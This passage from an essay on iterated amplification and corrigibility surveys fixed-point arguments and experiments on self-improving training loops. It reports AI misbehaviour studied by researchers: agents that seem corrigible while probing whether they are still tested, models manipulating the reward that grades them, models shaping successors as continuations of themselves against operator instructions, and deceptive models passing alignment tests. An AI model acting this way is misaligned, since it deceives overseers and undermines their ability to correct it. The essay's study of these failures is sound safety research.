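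In general, a model's loss on its own data is (γ/2 − sβ)θ². The stable model θ = 0 is therefore the worst one when s is above γ/(2β), and retraining converges to it when s is below γ/β. When s is between these values, retraining converges to the worst model. The shortfall can be arbitrarily large if θ can take a wider range of values.

In this example, the distance between θ and the retrained model, which corresponds to the one-round gap, shrinks by a quarter each round even as the results get worse. Judging how well the results serve their purpose therefore requires a measure from outside the loop. Miller and colleagues propose that developers first estimate how the data respond to the model, then choose the model that will do best once the data have responded. For amplification, this would require a separate measure of what H wants, but the fixed point was supposed to provide that.

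### A basin of attraction around corrigibility

If amplification isn't a contraction, the limit may depend on the starting point. The starting points that lead to a given limit are its basin of attraction. In the majority-vote example, the basin of the correct limit consists of all error rates below 50%.

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argues that acceptable outcomes have a broad basin too. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents prefer successors that share their preferences, so an agent with a distorted idea of the overseer's preferences will tend to pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even an agent that knows those preferences only roughly can tell that the overseer would want a better approximation. Errors should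 therefore shrink over generations if they are small enough to leave the agent corrigible. In terms of the example above, the repair rate would be high compared with the rate of new damage.

Christiano concluded that his induction should have been about corrigibility from the start. If small deviations correct themselves, only distinct, large failures can break the induction. But he excluded agents that are corrigible only as a means to long-term goals they share with the overseer, because a slight difference in goals would make them adversaries. He also accepted that learned corrigibility does not protect against robustness failures in the training that produced it.

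One reader suspected that the broad basin contains only agents that seem corrigible until they have a chance to turn on their overseers. Such an agent might spend 99% of its thinking on being helpful and 1% on working out whether it was still being tested. Christiano replied that this agent was never in the basin. The basin only means that an agent would leave it through a distinct failure rather than a gradual decline. Developers would still have to catch that failure, for instance by searching for inputs that provoke it or by examining the model's internals.

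*The limits of corrigibility* raises a different objection, that outside simple cases strong corrigibility requires working out human values first, and more so as an AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. Christiano thinks a rough understanding of people is enough to predict that they want the system to turn off when they press the button and don't want it to lie to them. That seems right for simple cases like these, but it is less clear for a long conversation in which H's views change, where telling persuasion from manipulation may depend on what H would endorse on reflection.

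Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would remain deferential as it became more intelligent. He compares a deferential superintelligence to one that believes 51 is prime and acts on that belief without ever finding a way around it. Such a mind may be possible, but most ways of thinking well would tend to undo the belief, and he expects them to undo deference too. Christiano answered that his method doesn't rely on corrigibility trained in one situation carrying over to another. He is interested in how much larger a model must be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its task.

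Max Harms argues in *0. CAST* (2024) that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. He also described a basin around this goal, but didn't expect training on people's local preferences to produce corrigibility automatically. He has since become more pessimistic. A model can be "almost corrigible" in its behaviour but built very differently from a corrigible model, so the last improvement might take a different architecture instead of a small adjustment. Harms also found that his formal definition of the goal would reward an AI for ruining the world, a flaw that the other researchers who read it had apparently missed.

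Jeremy Gillen helped change Harms's mind. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he imagines engineers who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They soon fix every leak they can see, which leaves the flaws that no lake test reveals. Similarly, developers test an AI before it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. Training against a bad behaviour may remove the behaviour but leave its cause. Gillen thinks this approach will almost certainly fail unless researchers first understand much better how such systems work.

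A commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice problems as they arose and report them. Gillen agreed that it could if the change was gradual, but expected many changes to be too quick, as when someone suddenly realises that they don't endorse a habit. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to break a habit or lose a religion. Gillen thought religion was a decent analogy, with the developers like a pastor who tries to catch doubts early, and accepted that this can sometimes work.

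Gillen's objection, applied to iterated amplification, is that a round can repair only faults that show up in H's work. If no question brings out a fault, H has no effect on it, much like the human who forwards every question. The basin of attraction may then be broad in some directions, with no correction in others.

### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

The induction also assumes that H with benign helpers is benign. Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't follow from the helpers being benign. If many good people each carry out one small step of a computer program by hand, and none of them understands what the program does, their goodness doesn't affect its output. Even if they are free to depart from the instructions, they can't tell which departures would help.

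Yudkowsky called Christiano's network of people who each work for a day a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules to produce replies in Chinese. Contrary to Searle's conclusion, the system as a whole might understand Chinese although the person doesn't, and Christiano's network might likewise pursue aims that no person in it has.

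A milder version of the problem can arise without a mysterious program. Suppose an operator wants YouTube to earn more money. One group of helpers decides that more views would achieve this, and asks a second group to increase views but doesn't explain why. The second group raises the view count by counting every view three times.

Christiano replied that he had never claimed that aligned parts are enough. In his view, a system becomes unaligned because of specific optimisation pressures. He wants to begin with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimisation. For example, they could search for the output that wins the most approval from the people in the system, and that output might deceive them. He saw the question of whether people can break difficult thinking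 into steps without relying on such searches as a disagreement about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he hoped to settle it by experiments on simple tasks.

For the training step, Christiano relies on what he calls informed oversight. A stronger overseer evaluates a weaker model's actions with some access to the model's internal workings, for example because the two share part of a network. The overseer also looks for situations where the model is likely to behave badly.

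Yudkowsky saw exact imitation as the most interesting part of the proposal, because a perfect copy of a good person has that person's aims and no others. He asked how quickly this advantage disappears as the copy becomes less exact. He thought a copy whose only flaw is slightly lower intelligence would probably still be safe. But if the standard is only that people can't tell the copy from the original, the copy could differ in any way they can't detect. He added that an AI able to imitate people this well could probably hide things from them.

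Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and that he couldn't rely on it. He aims for imperfect copies that may make many mistakes but don't do any harmful optimisation. He said he would largely conclude that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliable training was impossible.

The distance between policies can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't distinguish careless errors from sabotage. A guarantee about H's intentions has to restrict the kind of error as well as its size.

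Christiano later guessed that about half of the disagreement was over whether amplification can be safe at all. If it can, the same approach could probably produce a safe AI that doesn't rely on amplification but needs a great deal of computation, which is a reason to expect safe amplification to be difficult. He thought the other half was over whether anything like gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, can provide a worst-case guarantee.

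### A model that helps to grade itself

Training a separate model in every round is expensive, so Christiano considered using a single model that learns continuously while also helping H set its reward. He noticed that this setup could have a bad equilibrium, in which the model manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward favours manipulation.

Suppose the model can answer honestly or manipulatively, and H rates the answer 0 or 1. If H consults an honest model, H gives honest answers 1 and manipulative answers 0, and if H consults a manipulative model, the ratings are reversed. Both kinds of model are stable because each one's advice leads H to rate its own kind of answer higher.

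Christiano's first remedy is for H to rate some answers without the model's help. Suppose H does this for a share u of the answers and judges them correctly. If the model that helps with the rest is manipulative, a manipulative answer gets an average rating of 1 − u and an honest one gets u, so honest answers are rated higher only when u is above one half. Heavier penalties reduce the amount of checking needed. If H rates detected manipulation −9 instead of 0, the average for a manipulative answer falls to 1 − 10u, and u only has to exceed 1/11. But no penalty helps with manipulation that H can't recognise without help.

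The other remedy is to let H consult an older version of the model. If that version is honest, training never rewards manipulation. But if manipulation enters another way, such as through a distillation error, and H always consults the version from ten rounds earlier, then after ten rounds that version will be manipulative too. Both remedies partly bring back the separate rounds that the single model was supposed to replace, though Christiano thought they might require fewer resources.

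Steven Byrnes discusses a related idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). If an AI tries to maximise H's eventual approval, brainwashing H is a good plan, because H will approve afterwards, but the plan gets a low score if the present H evaluates it. Byrnes takes this comparison from Abram Demski, along with two difficulties in having H evaluate plans. No person could evaluate the billions of plans an AI considers, so a learned substitute would have to, and its judgement may differ from H's. Also, neither H nor a faithful substitute can evaluate a plan that uses concepts H has never heard of.

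Christiano uses amplification to avoid both difficulties, but the problem returns because H's evaluation then depends on helpers that could manipulate it. Byrnes doesn't believe that iterated amplification would work well, but he thinks people show that the underlying idea is possible. For example, someone who is proud of being honest because a person they admire values honesty will dislike the idea of tricking that person into thinking they are honest. One commenter doubted that imagined approval was a good guide, since nothing corrects it if it diverges from what is good.

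### Drift from one generation to the next

Values can also change without manipulation if H's work never touches on them. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes training on a model's own outputs as iterated learning, in which each generation learns from what the previous one produced. In theory, if the learners are approximately Bayesian, repeated rounds steadily amplify the biases they had before seeing any data.

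Suppose that every model is either frank or flattering, and that a learner's prior probability of being frank is 40%. The learner sees one example from its teacher, which reflects the teacher's character 90% of the time, and becomes frank with the probability given by Bayes' rule. If the first teacher is frank, the next model is frank with probability 78%. If each model then teaches the next, the probability falls to 46% after five generations and approaches the prior of 40%, so the first teacher's influence disappears in the limit. If H, who is frank, supplied the example in every round, the probability would stay at 78%.

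Each step in such a sequence can be too small to notice. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for models that repeatedly improve themselves, therefore measures drift from the initial model rather than the previous one. A hundred changes of 0.5% in the same direction would each pass a check that allowed 1% per round, but add up to 50%. In iterated amplification, most answers are supposed to differ from the initial model's, so this comparison makes sense only for behaviour that should stay the same, such as whether the model admits its mistakes.

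Finding the drift may not be enough to undo it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that unsafe changes can survive further training and reach successors through the data a model generates. Correcting these changes may damage useful abilities or leave traces in later models. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) examines how much the record of a system's transformations can show about whether it has inherited a property such as corrigibility. It treats the decision to accept a particular successor separately.

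The process that produces successors may change as well. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if an AI revises the mechanism that selects its successors, earlier guarantees about that mechanism need checking again. The formal results it cites on goal preservation are conditional and concern idealised agents, and it leaves open how well safety requirements hold over long sequences of updates. Iterated amplification seems less exposed to this problem because H stays the same. In the 2018 experiments, however, a trained model imitated H's part. If developers keep retraining that model, T changes from round to round, and so may its fixed points.

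Another approach is to design goals that an agent has no reason to protect. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn a goal into a corrigible version. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent an update to its goals without penalty, and this prediction determines its reward if it accepts the update. It therefore gains nothing by resisting. An extended version applies the same condition to any new agents that the agent creates. The method worked in two small grid worlds, but it requires a goal defined through rewards, and a model trained by imitation has no explicit goal to transform.

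Christiano's basin depends on models wanting successors that serve the overseer, and some current models behave differently. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tested models whose self-conception allowed a successor to count as another self. When these models could influence how the successor was built, they made it a continuation of themselves about half the time, against the operator's instruction. They usually also trained their self-conception into the successor, but wanted this only when the successor really would be a continuation of themselves. Iterated amplification leaves less room for this because a model influences its successor only through the subanswers it gives H, unless H also asks it how to train the next model.

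## What experiments with repeated training loops have found

Experiments can show whether real training loops settle, and at what level, but few follow iterated amplification closely. Most involve no human and take their training signal from an automatic checker or the model's own judgement.

### The 2018 amplification experiments

Christiano and colleagues used five kinds of puzzle, including the permutation task. In the other four, the model had to work out a variable's value from 64 linked definitions, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, or find the label attached to a connected group of points.

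The hand-written program that played H answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. With a real person as H, this would be the main saving. Amplification solved the tasks almost as quickly as supervised learning, with slightly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. In the permutation task, the fixed point X* consists of the correct answers, so test accuracy also measures how close the model came to X* on average.

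The questions in the network task are circular, because H looks for the first step on the route from x to y by asking the model that same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is better by the model's own distance estimates. The proof that training reaches a unique limit does not cover such questions. Training still succeeded, though this task took the most queries. The random neighbours supplied candidates that the model had not proposed, and H could check with certainty whether two points were connected.

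Two precautions may have helped training. The puzzles began with 8 elements and grew towards 64 as the model passed 85% accuracy at each size. Ordinary supervised learning needed a similar curriculum, though. The copies that answered subquestions used an average of the model's recent weights instead of the latest ones. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable, much as blending several rounds can stop a cycle.

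Christiano and colleagues listed several simplifications. A program decomposed the questions, so the results don't show whether people can decompose real tasks or whether a model could learn from their messier decompositions. Every puzzle had a correct answer that a computer could find. The model learned by imitation, whereas many important applications would probably need reinforcement learning. The initial pool of questions already covered the necessary subquestions, but developers would otherwise have to ensure that coverage themselves.

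### Loops with a limit that can be calculated

In November 2026 Wu and colleagues trained models towards the limit of their own repeated refinement. The limit is an accuracy of f/(f + b), where f is the share of wrong answers that a refinement step fixes and b is the share of right answers that it breaks. Each step multiplies the remaining gap to the limit by 1 − f − b. If f is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the limit is 75% and the multiplier is 0.6, so a model that starts at 50% reaches 60%, 66% and 69.6% in the first three steps.

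The measured rates predict the limit better than they predict how fast accuracy approaches it. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the average rates of 3.84% and 1.96% give a factor of 0.942 per step, so 55% of the initial gap to the limit should remain after ten steps. That would put accuracy at about 59%, but it was 63.6%. The comparison is rough because the rates are averages over two sets of problems and come from separate runs. Still, f probably isn't constant, since the easiest mistakes tend to be corrected first. For four versions of the refinement step, accuracy after ten steps was within 1.83 percentage points of the calculated limit, though it may still have been changing.

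Wu and colleagues tested the full method, which combines training with ten refinements per question, on five sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Parameters | Initial accuracy | After training and refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 34.8% | 50.5% |
| 4 billion | 55.8% | 69.6% |
| 8 billion | 60.1% | 72.2% |

Training and refinement together produced an average gain of 13.89 points, slightly more than the sum of the gains from training alone (5.79) and refinement alone (6.56). This is consistent with the theory, because after n rounds of exact training each refinement step has the same effect as n + 1 original steps.

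In one problem, a stick has a red end, and someone repeatedly picks one of the stick's pieces at random and halves it. The problem asks for the expected length of the piece with the red end after five splits, which is 63/256. The most common of the untrained model's eleven independent answers was 1/10, which appeared three times, while the right answer appeared only twice. Refinement took eleven attempts to reach the right answer before training and two after.

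Refinement appears able to correct a wrong majority answer, which training on majority votes tends to reinforce. On six problems where the initial majority answer was wrong, training on refinements raised the share of correct answers from 5.7% to 12.8%, and the majority answer became correct on two of the six. Four of the five competing methods ended below the initial 5.7%.

The theorem behind the method assumes exact distillation of whole solutions, but actual training adjusts the model's word-by-word predictions on short samples. Convergence to a single limit also requires that the starting solution eventually stops affecting the result of repeated refinement. The method's amplification step is simpler than most because it uses only one earlier solution at a time, so it can't increase the distance between two policies. The experiments don't show whether the method works on open-ended tasks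 or with models above 8 billion parameters. They also measure only accuracy, not how far the trained model's answers are from those of the limit.

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) measured the distance to a limit directly, but only in a small simulation. They studied a loop in which a model produces several answers, a scoring rule picks the best, and the model learns to give that answer in one attempt. With two answers per round and exact training, the model after t rounds gives the best of 2ᵗ answers from the original model. If 100 answers start out equally likely, the probability of the best one rises from 1% to 72% after seven rounds and to more than 99.99% after ten.

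Yang and colleagues simulated the training loop on 20 questions, each with 100 possible answers and random scores. Both the loop and a faster substitute converged to the known limit. They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds by three methods. On school mathematics, the model's score rose from 75.8% to 77.2% with their own method and fell from 75.4% to 74.9% with a competing method. The competing method raised the score on a common-sense test over the same rounds, so whether a loop seems to improve a model can depend on the test.

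### Teams of copies on research tasks

A more recent experiment comes closer to amplification and distillation on tasks without a single correct answer. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model tasks such as testing a trading strategy on past share prices and writing a report about it. The model writes a plan for a team of its own copies, setting out each copy's role, what it should report and the order of work. The copies carry out the plan, then the same model compares the result with the best so far and revises the plan.

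After this search, the model trains on records of the best runs, with the plan removed from the prompt, so it has to learn to organise the work without being told how. The first training set had 119 records from eight tasks.

Lee and colleagues ran two cycles and tested the models on three new tasks, with two stronger AI models as outside judges. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the first-cycle model to the original 53.9% of the time, and the second-cycle model to the original 69.9% of the time. They preferred the second-cycle model to the first-cycle model 60.8% of the time. The gains were still growing, but two cycles are too few to tell where they would end. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks outside research, the average score fell from 37.3 to 35.2 over the two cycles, a difference not much larger than the variation between trials.

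The model also became a better judge, although it trained only on records of solving tasks. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. This improvement is encouraging for a loop in which the model helps to evaluate its own successors. But the outside judges are also AI models, and different models often make the same mistakes, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with the truth.

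Planning limited the loop more than judging did. Lee and colleagues found that replacing only the judge with a stronger model improved the search for good plans less than replacing both the judge and the planner. In iterated amplification, H does the planning. Training did improve planning, since the original model did better with the trained model's plans than with its own in 64% of comparisons.

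### Gains that level off or reverse

Most loops that ran for more than two rounds made the largest gains early. *EvoCoT* (2025), a typical example, tests a method in which a model writes its own reasoning examples from questions with known answers. It reports that one model's average score rose from 63.6 to 66.7 in two rounds and didn't improve in the third. Another model's score rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then fell to 52.9. A weaker model improved slightly in the first round and got worse in the next two, perhaps because it couldn't write good enough examples.

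The choice of method affects when this happens. In a five-round test on medical questions in *Better, Faster* (2026), two established methods improved at first and then declined, possibly because they trained too much on easy questions. A new method that collected more hard examples kept improving, but by less each round. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model that rewrites formal proofs made most of its gains in the first two or three rounds. One measure of proof quality peaked in round two and two others peaked in round three.

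A training loop can keep improving the model even after progress within one round has stopped. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes a model that searches for programs to solve visual puzzles and then trains on its attempts. Search with an unchanged model stopped helping after about 5,200 attempts. Training raised the performance level at which the next search stopped helping, and a model with 7 billion parameters eventually solved 36.25% of the test puzzles. Ideally, amplification would work the same way, with H getting only so much from one version of the model and more from the next. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) also found gains in all four rounds of a loop in which a model fills in the unstated reasoning behind texts, although on one test the advantage was smaller in the fourth round.

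The sharpest reversal occurred in an experiment where a program checked the model's answers automatically. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes successful answers more likely. In one run, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, although the problems and the reward stayed the same. Lin argues that continued training narrows the model to a few brittle patterns that earned rewards earlier.

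A model that solved every problem would have kept earning the full reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain the collapse. The learning algorithm failed to keep the model near a good solution that the reward supported, even with penalties for moving the weights too far from their earlier values.

Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step campaigns, each starting from a model from the previous one. The final model solved an average of 11.8% of the problems. Stopping each campaign soon after the step where the previous one peaked, and continuing from the best saved model, raised this to 22.2%. A different reinforcement learning method gave 20.7% without early stopping, but accuracy still fell by about 17 points from its peak within a typical campaign. With both this method and early stopping, one of three chains collapsed in its last campaign.

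*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". That fits most of these results, but many loops ran for only three to five rounds, and a new round raised the puzzle-solving model's earlier ceiling. The causes of decline seem to differ. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reviews cases in which a problem generator exploited flaws in its reward or a model's answers became less varied, and says that nobody has yet given a unified explanation.

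### Chains in which each model supervises a stronger one

Iterated amplification can keep the same network throughout, but a model can also supervise a larger one at each step. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) did this with chess puzzles in *Trust Functions*, starting with a teacher that had 0.6 billion parameters and solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. A small network, trained on puzzles with known solutions, used the teacher's internal activity to estimate which of the teacher's answers were correct. The larger student learned only from the answers rated most likely to be correct, then became the next teacher.

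The last three models in the chain solved these shares of the test puzzles, compared with other ways of training models of the same size:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with filtered answers | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Chain with unfiltered answers | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered answers from the first teacher only | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
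| Recorded correct solutions | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

The filtered chain beat training on the recorded solutions, mostly because of the choice of puzzles. About 95% of the answers that the filter selected from the first teacher were correct, and replacing the incorrect ones with recorded solutions slightly lowered the students' scores. A chess engine rated some of the answers marked wrong as stronger moves.

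The gains accumulated along the chain, but the students also got larger, so the experiment can't show whether a model of fixed size would reach a limit. The filter also needed puzzles with known solutions, and it worked much less well when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one type of task and applied it to another.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. They had models play four games in which the overseer had to identify a hidden enemy, judge a debate, spot a secret flaw in a program or stop a simulated AI from escaping. They expressed ability in Elo points, as chess ratings do.

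Engels and colleagues played only single steps, then calculated a chain's chance of success by multiplying the chances for its steps. For a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best chains had a calculated chance of success of 51.7% in the debate game, where guessing gives 50%, and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games.

In their formula, adding steps can first help and then hurt, because smaller steps are easier but each one is another chance to fail. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, both sides improve equally with general ability, and the final model is 800 points above the first overseer. A single step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 25%, four steps 33% and eight steps 27%. The calculation assumes that a failure at one step doesn't affect the others, but Engels and colleagues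 warn that real steps may depend on one another. Another limitation is that the opponents acted deceptively because they were instructed to, not because training had made them deceptive.

### Changes in values and safety behaviour

The results so far concern accuracy, win rates and scores, and don't show whether a model's values stayed the same. Even training on harmless tasks might change those values. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that entirely benign training data can erode a model's safety training.

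Some studies compare successive commercial models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Violations became less common in five families and more common in four, with the largest increases in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9 points). In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight releases, attempts to provoke harmful answers succeeded more often with newer GPT and Claude models and less often with newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Developers can change the data, training method and safety measures between releases, so these comparisons provide little evidence about what a fixed training loop would do.

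Drift can also occur without retraining. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a community of AI agents whose safety constraints weakened as their conversations accumulated. It is a case study, and the mechanism differs from distillation, but H could face something similar when a long exchange with the model fills with the model's own assumptions.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates generations of models that survive by passing alignment tests. Most testing strategies ended with deceptive models that scored highly but had low true value. Only a combination of improving evaluators and changing tests significantly improved all the measured outcomes. The simulation shows how selection by a fixed test can go wrong, but not how often this would happen in real training.

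Measuring drift in a real loop seems feasible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* created drift of known strength by training two models on medical advice and varying how much of it was harmful, from none to all. The resulting change was concentrated in particular traits, and a single overall score would have missed it. Most of the noise came from the tested model answering differently each time, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would. Developers could run such a test after every round, and also test an unchanged model repeatedly to see how much variation to expect.

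### Distance to the fixed point when nobody can check the answers

None of these experiments measures how far a trained model is from a known fixed point on tasks whose answers people can't check. The 2018 puzzles and the simulation by Yang and colleagues have known limits, but a computer can find every correct answer in both. Wu and colleagues needed correct answers to estimate the rates that determine their limit. Lee and colleagues used tasks that are hard to grade, but nobody knows the limit of their loop.

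The combination is difficult because calculating X* for such a task would generally mean carrying out the whole tree of human consultations. The one-round gap is easier to measure, but the recent training loops described here don't provide that measurement either, because they had no person in H's role.
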